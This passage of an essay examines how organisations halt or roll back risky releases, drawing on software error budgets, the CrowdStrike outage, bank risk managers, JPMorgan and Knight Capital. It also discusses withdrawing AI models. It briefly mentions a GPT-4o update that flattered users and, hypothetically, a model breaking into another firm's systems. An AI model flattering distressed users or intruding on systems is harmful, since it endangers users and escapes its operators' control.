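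Garbarino and Moolenaar argued that models are harder to trace than equipment, because a firm can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that other firms use. For example, the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out such models because of geopolitical risk.

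The estimate of years comes from the comparison with hardware. The chairmen wrote that replacing the models themselves can take months, which seems more plausible for a firm that knows which models it is running. They were arguing for restrictions on Chinese models and support for American ones, so they had reason to stress the danger. Their point about tracing is stronger, and it applies to open-weight models from any country. Even if every American firm deleted its copies, the models would still be available elsewhere. This permanence is an advantage for many users, because no developer can take the model away from them as OpenAI took away GPT-4o.

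### Stopping now or waiting for evidence

An example with invented figures shows how waiting can make a problem harder to fix. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model will cause a single accident costing $100 million. The model has 100,000 dependants, and stopping would cost $80 each, or $8 million in total. The expected cost of carrying on is $10 million, so it is better to stop.

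The company decides instead to wait six months for a study. By then the number of dependants will have doubled, and stopping will cost $16 million. This example assumes, in the company's favour, that the accident cannot happen before the study is finished.

Suppose the study gives the right answer 60% of the time, whether or not the danger is real. If it indicates danger, Bayes' rule raises the probability to (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4), or about 14%. The expected cost of the accident is then $14 million, which is still less than the cost of stopping. If the study indicates no danger, the probability falls to about 7%, which weakens the case for stopping. The company will carry on whatever the result, so the study doesn't help it decide.

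The table shows what happens if the company keeps waiting, dependants keep doubling, and every new study of the same quality indicates danger.

| Time | Dependants | Cost of stopping | Probability of the accident | Expected cost of the accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100,000 | $8 million | 10% | $10 million |
| 6 months | 200,000 | $16 million | 14% | $14 million |
| 12 months | 400,000 | $32 million | 20% | $20 million |
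| 18 months | 800,000 | $64 million | 27% | $27 million |

The evidence of danger grows stronger with every study, but the cost of stopping grows faster.

Waiting makes sense if the evidence will be reliable enough. A perfect study would lead the company to stop only if the danger was real, so the expected cost of waiting six months would be 10% of $16 million, or $1.6 million. With these figures, waiting is better than stopping now if the study is right more than about 72% of the time. If the accident could happen during the wait, the study would have to be right more often.

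The example also assumes that the accident costs the same however many people use the model. When each new user adds to the harm, as with a chatbot that flatters people, growth increases the harm from carrying on as well as the cost of stopping. A company may still carry on because other people suffer much of the harm. If the company in the example had to pay the full cost of stopping but only half the cost of the accident, it would compare $8 million with $5 million and never stop.

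Partial measures can make it easier to act early. *Deployment Corrections* lists many, such as limiting how often people can use a model, turning off one feature, or keeping access only for customers who would be in danger without it. Suppose a restriction costs $2 million and prevents 80% of the expected harm. It is worth imposing if the accident's probability is above 2.5%, whereas a full stop is worthwhile only above 8%. The framework recommends a low threshold for mild measures and a high one for a shutdown, since too many false alarms would teach staff to ignore the alerts.

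### When hosted software is easier to fix

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can often change it for everyone within hours. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. By contrast, the maker of a faulty drug has to reach packets already in people's homes, and airlines had to keep the Boeing 737 MAX on the ground while its maker worked on a fix. A hosted model is also easy to restore, as OpenAI showed with GPT-4o, so a company that pauses one over a false alarm can usually put it back the same day.

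Tay and Galactica were easy to shut down because neither had been available long enough for many users to depend on it. Once many users depend on a model, its developer may be afraid to switch it off. The developer also needs to decide in advance who may order a shutdown and on what grounds. *Beyond Training* (2026) looks at whether AI platforms document procedures for limiting access, suspending a customer, retiring a model and, in a catastrophe, closing the whole platform. Four vendors partly document these procedures.

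A rollback also requires a safe version to return to, which OpenAI did not have in April 2025. It does not undo the harm already done. *AI Debris* therefore recommends that an organisation keep a record of a system's outputs and their effects when withdrawing it, so that someone can trace the damage.

Withdrawing a product quickly can itself be dangerous. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in Cambridge, England, had a GPT-4o companion called Jayce and said it made her more confident. Before OpenAI retired the model for good, she warned that losing it could lead some users to suicide. OpenAI could remove the model from everyone on the same day, but if she was right, those users needed time and support to let go of it.

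## How do software teams release fast and still stop?

Software teams face a smaller version of this problem every week. Any release may break a service that people depend on, but a team that stops releasing cannot improve the service. Google decides when to stop by using an error budget, the amount of failure a service may have in a given period before new releases must halt.

### How an error budget works

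At Google, product developers write new features and site reliability engineers keep the services running. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering, argues that a service should not aim for perfect reliability. Each further improvement may cost a hundred times as much as the one before, and someone whose phone works 99% of the time cannot tell whether a service works 99.99% or 99.999% of the time.

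The product managers therefore choose a target below 100%. Suppose they choose 99.9% over 30 days, or 43,200 minutes. The service may then fail for 0.1% of that time, which gives it a budget of 43.2 minutes. A complete outage of ten minutes uses 23% of the budget. An hour in which one request in ten fails counts as six minutes and uses 14%. Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes, because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always working. With the same target, a service that receives a million requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them.

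Developers can keep releasing while some of the error budget remains. When it runs out, under Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018) for an imaginary mobile game, the team halts all changes except security fixes and repairs to the most urgent faults until the game is back within its target. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must review what went wrong and commit to at least one top-priority fix. The chief technology officer settles any dispute about the calculation.

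Halting releases works because changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages, according to Thurgood. A service that nobody touches will usually keep running.

### Settling the quarrel in advance

Google judges developers largely on how fast they release and reliability engineers on how seldom the service fails. Without an error budget, the two groups would argue over each release. The developers know more about how they wrote and tested the code, while the reliability engineers know more about how well the service is running. Neither group can easily check the other's case, so the outcome may depend on who negotiates better.

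With an error budget, teams argue about the reliability target once, before anyone knows whose release will be stopped. After that, the monitoring system measures how much of the budget is left. Developers also have their own reason to be careful, because a sloppy release in the first week could use up the budget and block the launch they want in the fourth. Google reports that when the budget is nearly gone, developers themselves push for more testing.

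This only works if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch, a condition that Google mentions in brackets. Google also suggests that a team struggling to launch new features may choose to loosen the reliability target, which makes the budget larger. That is sensible if users would not notice the difference, but a team that simply dislikes the limit will also want to loosen it.

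Even at Google, a full freeze is unpopular. Google Cloud (2018) calls it a drastic last resort and suggests milder steps first, such as agreeing to shift some of the team's time from features to reliability. A freeze is still a fairly easy limit to keep, because old failures drop out of the four-week window, the budget recovers, and developers can release again, usually before a competitor has gained much.

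### Staging, switches, rollback and reviews

An error budget limits how much failure a team accumulates, but it does little to limit the size of any one failure. Teams limit that with a staged rollout, giving a change to a small share of users first and widening it only if the measurements stay good. Engineers call the first group a canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas.

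A canary catches common faults while few users are exposed. Suppose a service with ten million users gives a change to 1% of them. If a fault affects one user in a thousand, about 100 people in the canary will encounter it, and the team can stop the release. If it affects one user in a million, there is about a 90% chance that nobody in the canary will encounter it, but about ten people will after the full release. A canary also misses harms that take longer to appear than the team is willing to wait.

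A feature flag is a switch in the code that lets a team turn one feature on or off without releasing new software. If the new payment page fails, the team can switch it off and leave everything else alone. But flags multiply the number of versions that need testing, since 20 independent switches allow more than a million combinations. Teams also forget old flags, and a reused flag contributed to the trading firm Knight Capital's losses in 2012.

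Automatic rollback software monitors the error rate after a release and restores the previous version if the rate gets too high. It works at any hour, and nobody has to admit a mistake before it acts. However, it cannot respond to harms that its measurements don't cover, and it may not be able to repair data that the faulty version has already changed.

After a failure, many teams hold a blameless review. They ask how an ordinary mistake could cause so much damage, and they agree not to punish the person who made it, so that staff will describe honestly what they did. The review can uncover causes that no monitor records, such as a confusing instruction or a warning that staff had learned to ignore. But a team can only review a failure that somebody has noticed, and the review changes nothing if the team never makes the repairs. This is presumably why Thurgood's policy gives at least one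 repair top priority.

### CrowdStrike's unstaged update

CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon that watches for attacks on its customers' computers. Part of the program runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where one fault can crash the whole machine.

In 2024 CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. It released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not use stages for the small files that told Falcon how to recognise new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes these files as configuration data rather than code. According to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*, the company sent them out 10 to 12 times a day.

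In the version of Falcon that CrowdStrike released in February 2024, the definition for one type of file called for 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. The tests did not reveal this because they used a wildcard for the 21st input. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never had to look for the missing value. The first four files CrowdStrike sent to customers also used the wildcard, and they worked.

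On 19 July CrowdStrike sent a file that required a specific value for a 21st input. When Falcon looked for that input, it read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checking software had approved the file because it was also written for 21 inputs. The company had trusted the file partly because earlier ones had worked, but none of them had used the 21st input, so their success didn't show that it would work.

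CrowdStrike sent the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file had affected 8.5 million Windows devices. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services, including airlines.

CrowdStrike stopped the damage from spreading in little more than an hour, which would be a good response time for a website, but withdrawing the file did not repair machines that had already crashed. According to GeekWire, the remedy was to start the machine in safe mode, a stripped-down form of Windows, and delete the file. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that more than 97% of its Windows sensors were online again by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

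An error budget would not have helped, because it only blocks later releases and this one did all the damage. A staged rollout almost certainly would have helped. The fault did not depend on anything unusual that users did, so it would probably have appeared within minutes on the first few hundred machines. Staging leaves customers outside the first group without protection against a new attack while they wait, but a short wait would have been enough to catch this fault.

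CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) concluded that the company should release every file of this kind in stages. CrowdStrike now sends each file to a canary and then to larger and larger groups, pausing to collect measurements before each step. It also added a check that stops the program reading past the end of the list. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), customers can delay updates on their most important machines, and Falcon can detect when a machine keeps crashing and automatically put it into safe mode. Automatic safe mode matters most for repair time, because in 2024 people often had to put machines into safe mode one by one.

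CrowdStrike knew how to release changes in stages, but did so only for those it thought of as software. An AI company could make the same mistake if it released new models in stages but changed a safety filter, or a model's standing instructions, for everyone at once.

### Speed and stability together

DORA, a research programme that has belonged to Google Cloud since 2018, has argued for more than a decade that teams don't have to choose between releasing often and releasing safely. In the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), Gene Kim, who worked on the early surveys, recalls that companies once found releases so dangerous that they made only one a year. The 2013 survey suggested that reliability required smaller releases, made far more often. This makes sense, because a team has fewer changes to check when a small release breaks something.

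DORA measures speed by how often a team releases, how long a finished change takes to reach users, and how long the team takes to recover from a failed release. It measures instability by the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned responses to an incident.

The evidence comes mainly from surveys. Nearly 5,000 people answered DORA's survey in June and July 2025, and the researchers also interviewed 78 software workers. They recruited some respondents through a paid panel and others through social media, email and word of mouth, so people who care about these practices may be over-represented. Respondents also judged their own performance. DORA itself cites an experiment by the research group METR in which AI tools slowed developers down by 19%, although the developers believed the tools had made them 20% more efficient.

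A survey taken at one time cannot easily separate cause from effect. Good automated tests can help a team both release quickly and have fewer failures, so a slow team that started releasing more often without improving its tests might have more failures. DORA's researchers acknowledge this difficulty, and in 2025 they stopped calling their results "effects" and described them as comparisons between similar people. The surveys do support the weaker claim that speed and stability can go together.

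Surveys of AI-assisted coding cast doubt on that claim. In 2024 DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in delivery speed and a 7.2% rise in instability. In 2025 greater use of AI was associated with faster delivery, but still with more instability. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the two surveys had measured these relationships differently, so the sizes are hard to compare. The direction of each relationship is more informative than its size.

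DORA found no sign in its 2025 data that using AI reduced the harm from instability. Unstable teams still reported worse products and more burnout, which counts against the argument that instability matters less if AI also helps a team fix its faults faster.

DORA's surveys found that heavier users of AI had less stable software delivery. Two possible biases should have made AI look better, so neither seems likely to explain this result. First, DORA's measure of AI adoption includes how much people trust what the AI produces, and people who have seen AI code fail presumably trust it less. Second, Google sells AI coding tools, so it has a commercial interest in favourable findings. Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to the volume of changes. AI lets developers write more code, and without good automated testing and fast feedback, more changes mean more failures.

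DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) presents a financial model built on the earlier research. It warns companies to expect a period of lower productivity and greater instability when they adopt AI, but does not treat this as a reason to delay. According to InfoQ (2026), its sample calculation assumes that the share of failed changes rises from 5% to 6%, at a cost of $344,000 in downtime.

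A one-point rise in the failure rate adds more downtime when the number of changes also grows. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month, 5% of them fail, and each failure takes its service down for eight minutes. The team uses 40 of the 43.2 minutes of downtime in its error budget and can keep releasing. If AI doubles the number of changes and 6% fail, the team has 12 failures and 96 minutes of downtime. Even at the old failure rate, it would have had 80 minutes. In either case, the team would have to stop releasing and improve its testing before it could benefit from the extra speed, which is the purpose of an error budget.

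### An error budget for AI behaviour

A team can set an error budget for an AI service's outages, as it can for any other service. Setting one for the model's outputs and actions is harder, because the method requires harms that appear quickly and that the team can count and undo. AI harms vary widely in how well they meet these three conditions.

| Harm | Countable? | Soon visible? | Reversible? |
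|---|---|---|---|
| The service is down | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| A known bad habit, such as calculator hacking | Yes, by grading samples | Yes | Mostly |
| Emotional dependence on a model | Partly | No | Slowly, if at all |
| A leak of private data | Once someone finds it | Sometimes | No |
| Misuse of published weights | No | Rarely | No |

Long before chatbots, Google's engineers recognised that a failure can cause harm and loss of trust, but they found these very hard to measure, so they measured unplanned downtime instead. Downtime is a reasonable substitute for a search engine, but by that measure a chatbot that flatters a distressed user is working perfectly. User ratings can also mislead. Test users liked the GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew for flattery, so a canary that relied on their ratings would have passed it.

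Some misbehaviour can be counted well enough to try setting a budget for it. Suppose OpenAI had set a budget of 1 extremist reply per 100,000. GPT-5.1's measured rate was 2.0 per 100,000, twice that budget, so the rule would have stopped further releases without anyone having to argue that the increase was serious.

But the figure would depend heavily on the grader. If an automated grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 100,000, false alarms alone would use up the budget. Thurgood's policy allows for errors that monitors miscategorise, but a failed request is usually easy to recognise, while people may honestly disagree about whether a reply is extremist. The company would also be choosing the grader whose results determine whether it may release.

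A budget expressed as a rate also allows twice as many harmful replies if the number of users doubles. Few people would mind this for failed page loads, but it is much harder to defend for replies that encourage self-harm.

Google's engineers budget for some faults but not others. In their example, a contacts app sometimes fails to show profile pictures, and the team repairs the fault while the app keeps running. If the app shows one user's private contacts to another, they think it would be appropriate to take the whole service down. An AI company similarly needs budgets for minor faults and an immediate stop for serious ones, such as a model breaking into another firm's systems.

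A freeze also prevents only the harm that new releases would cause. If the model people already use is harmful, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, a freeze leaves it in place and may delay a safer one. The team then needs a rule for restricting or withdrawing the current model.

Staged release transfers to AI more easily. OpenAI used a form of it when it brought back its paused internal model for a limited group. Businesses also often withdraw AI agents. Digital Journal's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (2026) reports a global survey in which 74% of enterprises had rolled back a customer-facing agent after deploying it. Evidently most of them could still withdraw an agent after release, but the figure doesn't measure how much harm the agents did first.

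Businesses are also becoming more cautious about letting automated checks decide what agents may release. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% either let some of the agents' changes go live on automated checks alone or planned to within a year, compared with 56% in August. The 19-point drop may partly reflect differences in who answered.

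Alternatively, a person can approve each change, but this works only if they have time to read it. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* associates AI use with a 441% increase in the median time a proposed change spends in review, based on 2026 data. Faros AI sells tools for measuring software teams, so it has an interest in finding problems.

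## What has finance learned about giving risk managers power?

Someone who reviews an AI agent's changes needs both the time to read them and the authority to reject them. For decades, banks have employed risk managers to reject excessive risks, and economists have tried to measure whether this makes banks safer. Finance's failures are also unusually well documented. In 2012, JPMorgan lost about $6 billion and the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million, although both had set limits that should have stopped the losses early.

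### The three lines model

Many banks follow the three lines model, which divides risk work among those who run the business, those who check them, and internal auditors. Suppose a lending desk wants to finance an office tower. The desk, as the first line, judges whether the developer can repay. A risk manager in the second line checks that judgement and whether the loan would take the bank over its limit for property. Internal auditors, the third line, later examine whether the first two did their jobs. The auditors report to the board so that the managers they criticise cannot suppress their findings.

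The model's origins are unclear, according to Davies and Zhivitskaya's *Three Lines of Defence* (2018). It spread after the financial crisis of 2007–08, when regulators blamed boards and senior managers for ignoring the risks in their strategies and recommended the model as part of the remedy. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, included it in its 2011 principles on operational risk, meaning losses from failures of people, processes and systems. By 2018 financial firms in many countries were using it, though Davies and Zhivitskaya describe its effectiveness as untested.

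In Britain, where the cost of rescuing banks had peaked at £133 billion, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a group of MPs and peers, attacked the model in *Changing banking for good* (2013). The commission thought the model had blurred responsibilities and promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". In its view, risk, compliance and audit officers had lacked the status to challenge the people doing the deals, and staff had followed procedures without using their judgement.

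Three checks can give false comfort. Suppose each line, working alone, would miss 20% of bad loans. If the lines make their mistakes independently, only 0.8% of bad loans get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if the risk managers and auditors see only what the desk shows them, they will tend to miss the same loans as the desk, and the share could be close to 20%. Interviews in Enterprise Risk (2020), a magazine for risk managers, suggest this is a realistic worry. Some interviewees said that the first and second lines did not know the same things, and that first-line staff did not really think of themselves as a line.

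The model's defenders blame banks for its poor results. *Whose Line Is It Anyway?*, a paper by Daisley, McGuire and colleagues for the consultancy Oliver Wyman, argues that the idea is sound but that firms adopt it half-heartedly. The Chartered IIA, a professional body for internal auditors, adds that disputes over who is responsible for what under the model may be healthy, because a firm that disagrees about this needs to discuss it.

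The model's defenders are hard to prove wrong because they can blame any failure on half-hearted adoption. Risk managers themselves seem ambivalent. Risk.net's *The three lines of defence* describes a London conference at which the same people called the model both "perfect" and "hugely flawed". Banks including HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander have since revised it, according to *The three lines of defence: a Sisyphean labour?*. Some placed risk controllers inside the first line, which brought them closer to the decisions but was expensive.

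### Measuring a risk manager's standing

If half-hearted adoption is the problem, banks that give their risk managers real standing should do better than banks that only appoint them. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger risk controls, lower risk*, tested this on 72 listed American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which together held 78% of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

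Ellul and Yerramilli read the companies' annual filings from 1994 to 2009 and recorded six facts about each company in each year. Four were about the chief risk officer, the executive responsible for risk across the company, and two were about the board committee that oversees risk.

| Part of the index | Average across companies and years |
|---|---|
| There is a chief risk officer | 80.6% |
| The chief risk officer is an executive officer | 40.2% |
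| The chief risk officer is among the five best-paid executives | 20.5% |
| The chief risk officer's pay, without shares and options, compared with the chief executive's | 31.3% |
| At least one independent director on the risk committee has worked in finance | 30.7% |
| The risk committee meets more often than the average one | 43.9% |

Most companies had a chief risk officer, but only a fifth paid that person like a top executive. Ellul and Yerramilli used pay as a crude but hard-to-fake sign of power. Companies publish pay only for their top five executives, so when the chief risk officer was not among them, the researchers assumed a figure just below that of the fifth executive. They combined the six facts into one index using principal component analysis, which weights the facts to capture as much of their shared variation as possible. This meant they did not have to decide for themselves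 which facts mattered most.

The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It was 4.7% across the whole sample.

Companies that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits, better share returns and lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. A company one standard deviation higher on the index, roughly the gap between an average company and one in the top sixth, had 10.6% lower tail risk and an 89% higher return on assets. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against taking the size of these differences too literally, because the comparison cannot account for every difference between companies. High scorers also seemed at first to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but that difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed more flexibly for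 company size.

Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the same step up the index was associated with a fall in tail risk of between 5.4% and 13.2%, depending on the method. For a typical company, that would reduce the average fall on a bad day from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%, which is useful but not enough to make a reckless bank safe.

Companies that scored high on the index had better share returns during the crisis, but in other years the index had no association with returns. A board that weakened its risk managers in a quiet year could therefore expect no fall in the share price. Like any durable limit, a strong risk function is difficult to keep because its benefit isn't visible until it is needed.

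It is harder to tell whether the risk managers caused any of this. A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and hire a powerful risk officer, in which case the officer might deserve little of the credit. Ellul and Yerramilli found that the banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their controls the most afterwards, and that their controls remained weaker than other banks' for years. This is evidence against the idea that banks adjust their controls to their risks. It suggests that a bank's attitude to risk persists, which makes it harder to separate the officer's influence from that of the culture that led the bank to appoint the officer.

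To get round this problem, the researchers compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent culture. Tail risk was still lower after the index rose. But after a scare, a bank might cut its risks and promote its risk officer in the same year. The researchers therefore predicted each company's index from how much other companies of similar size had strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000, since a bank's later change in attitude should not affect its competitors' earlier decisions. The result held again. This method assumes that the competitors' changes had no other connection with the company's later risk, which is plausible but impossible to prove. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that both explanations are probably partly true and very difficult to tell apart.

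The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a different kind of test, because it required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared the banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied and, for the committees, with banks just too small for the law to apply. Risk fell generally after the law passed, but the new committees and officers did not seem to be the reason. Risk was significantly lower in only 3% of the researchers' 120 statistical tests, and significantly higher in 14%, according to the summary they wrote in 2023 for Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog.

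These findings don't contradict Ellul and Yerramilli's. The law required a committee and an officer to exist, and a bank can comply by giving somebody a title, while the earlier index also measured rank, pay and experience. The later study also had no banking crisis after the law took effect, and strong controls had seemed to matter most in a crisis. Alternatively, the earlier result may mostly reflect cautious banks choosing both stronger controls and lower risk. In either case, telling a company to appoint a risk officer is unlikely to be enough.

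### JPMorgan changes its ruler

JPMorgan had a reputation for some of the best risk management in banking. Its Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. In early 2012, the office's London traders built up positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The positions were so large that other traders called the man behind them the "London Whale".

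The office had many risk limits and broke them 330 times in the first four months of 2012, according to Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going*, which reported on a Senate investigation published in March 2013. One of the main limits applied to value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should not exceed on, say, 95 days out of 100. In January the bank adopted a new model for calculating it, and the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, was among those who approved the changes in how the bank measured risk. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the Senate report, states that the new model cut the measured risk by 50% overnight.

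Suppose a desk has a limit of $100 million and a value at risk of $120 million, so it has to sell something. If a new model halves the estimate to $60 million, the desk is well within its limit, even though neither the limit nor the portfolio's actual risk has changed. The desk can then make its positions two-thirds larger before reaching the limit again.

The office also breached other limits. In February, one group of measures reached about 270% of the permitted level, and the office's head, Ina Drew, agreed to raise the limit, which she called "old and outdated". According to an internal email, the breach stood at 1,074% by 17 April and had lasted 71 days. The office had no limits on how much it could concentrate in one kind of investment.

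One warning did get through in February, when another of the bank's risk measures projected that the trades could lose $6.3 billion, which turned out to be about right. ABI's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors* reports that a key risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage", so in this case a risk manager took the traders' side.

The bank also sent reports of the breaches to its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). OCC officials later told the Senate that they had been concentrating on parts of the bank they considered riskier. According to Treasury & Risk (2013), the OCC's chief examiner at the bank recalled executives shouting at his staff and calling them stupid when they asked questions.

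There were 330 breaches in four months, so they had become routine, much as eroded O-rings had at NASA. Some of the limits may have been out of date, but a bank can bring its positions back within a limit before arguing to change it, whereas JPMorgan let its positions grow during the argument.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

JPMorgan had months to act on its limits, but Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, had less than an hour. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, reconstructs what happened.

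Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. In July 2012 it updated SMARS for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 it moved the counter Power Peg relied on to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg afterwards.

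Knight installed the new code in stages over several days on the eight servers that ran SMARS. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began to fill customers' orders with the old function, which no longer stopped when it should. It sent millions of orders into the market to fill 212 small ones. In about 45 minutes Knight bought and sold 397 million shares, which left it holding $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own. Getting out of those positions cost more than $460 million.

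Staff noticed quickly that something was wrong. The unwanted shares were piling up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. On average, the positions grew by about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit in under a second, and a limit a hundred times higher in under a minute and a half, too quickly for anyone watching a screen to enforce either one.

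SMARS stayed connected to the market while the technicians looked for the fault. The SEC found that in one attempted repair, the technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse, because those servers then began to run Power Peg as well. Rolling back is usually the safest response to a bad release, but here the old version contained the fault.

Knight already had a duty to prevent this. In November 2010 the SEC had adopted the market access rule, which applies to firms that connect directly to stock exchanges. These firms must have controls that reject orders that appear to be mistakes or would take a customer, or the firm itself, past a preset credit or capital threshold. Each firm must control these checks directly and exclusively, so it cannot leave them to the customers who trade through it. It must also review them regularly, and its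 chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

Most importantly, the rule requires the check to happen before an order reaches the market. A trader who wants to exceed the threshold has to persuade somebody to change it first, whereas traders at JPMorgan could exceed a limit and discuss it afterwards. But an automatic block can also stop good orders, for instance on a day of wild but genuine trading, and customers may lose money while they wait. A firm therefore has to set the threshold well above normal business, which is possible when the failure it fears is as extreme as Knight's.

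The rule did not protect Knight, because Knight had not properly followed it. Most of its controls checked orders before they reached SMARS, and none compared the orders leaving the program with those that had entered it. The chief executive's certificate for 2012 did not certify that the controls complied with the rule. One of Knight's trading groups did have the right safeguard, an automatic shutdown for some strategies when losses grew too large, but Knight had not applied it everywhere. CrowdStrike's use of staged releases was similarly incomplete.

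Knight settled the SEC's case for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. That was under 3% of what the error had cost it. The losses had pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and were probably a stronger deterrent to other firms than the fine. The law firm WilmerHale's advice to clients, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, concluded that firms need controls that can halt a system when it starts behaving abnormally.

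### Effective challenge

An automatic limit works only if the number it checks is accurate, as JPMorgan found with its new model. American bank regulators had already addressed this problem in April 2011, in guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. A model here is a method that turns data into an estimate, such as a credit score or a value at risk, and model risk is the chance of loss from relying on a model that is wrong or misused. The regulators asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who can get the model changed.

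Risk managers need to understand the model, be independent enough to criticise it, and have enough influence that others act on what they find. A firm can easily appoint someone who has only some of these qualities. A junior analyst may understand a model well but have no power to stop its use, and a senior director who has that power may not see what is wrong with the model.

JPMorgan's model reviewers approved a value-at-risk model with flaws that a challenger could have found. The bank's own task force reported in 2013 that the model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and that one formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, as its author had intended. Because the sum is twice the average, the mistake probably halved the volatility in that calculation.

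On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists three other documents that the regulators withdrew at the same time, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a handbook for bank examiners.

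The new text keeps the principle of effective challenge and defines it in much the same way, as the work of people with expertise, independence and standing. But it puts less weight on structure, stating that the quality of a model's validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk function. Banks should normally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent business need prevents this, they should consider limiting the model's use or watching it more closely in the meantime. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

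A footnote in the guidance includes ordinary machine-learning models, such as one that predicts which borrowers will default. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to choose suitable controls for these under their general risk management. KPMG (2026) noted that the regulators planned to ask for information about AI models, including generative and agentic AI.

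The regulators had a reasonable case for the exclusion. Validation usually compares a model's estimates with what later happened, and it is not obvious how to do that for a chatbot that drafts letters to customers. Detailed rules might also have been obsolete within a year. But the exclusion leaves banks with specific official advice on challenging a fairly well-understood credit model and only general advice on an AI agent that might act on that model's output. A bank that buys its AI from a developer will also find the system harder to challenge because, according to the guidance, vendors may not share their code, data or methods.

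### Named managers

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards thought that unclear responsibility had suited senior bankers. They could not be punished for what they had not seen, so they had a reason not to look. Those who could not plead ignorance could say that everyone had agreed to the decision, which the Commission called the "Murder on the Orient Express" defence.

The Commission proposed that banks assign each key responsibility to a named senior person, who would keep it even after delegating the work or taking the decision in a committee. If the bank then failed in that area, the person would have to show that they had taken all reasonable steps to prevent it. The Commission also wanted a criminal offence of reckless misconduct, and wanted banks to defer more of senior people's pay, often for up to ten years, so that the banks could cancel it if things went wrong. Deferred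 pay is particularly well suited to risks that are discovered late, because a yearly bonus rewards a decision long before anyone knows whether it was a good one.

The UK Government agreed to create the criminal offence, and the new regime for senior managers began in March 2016. The regime leaves a bank largely free to choose its products and organise its work, provided the regulators know who is accountable for each part of the business.

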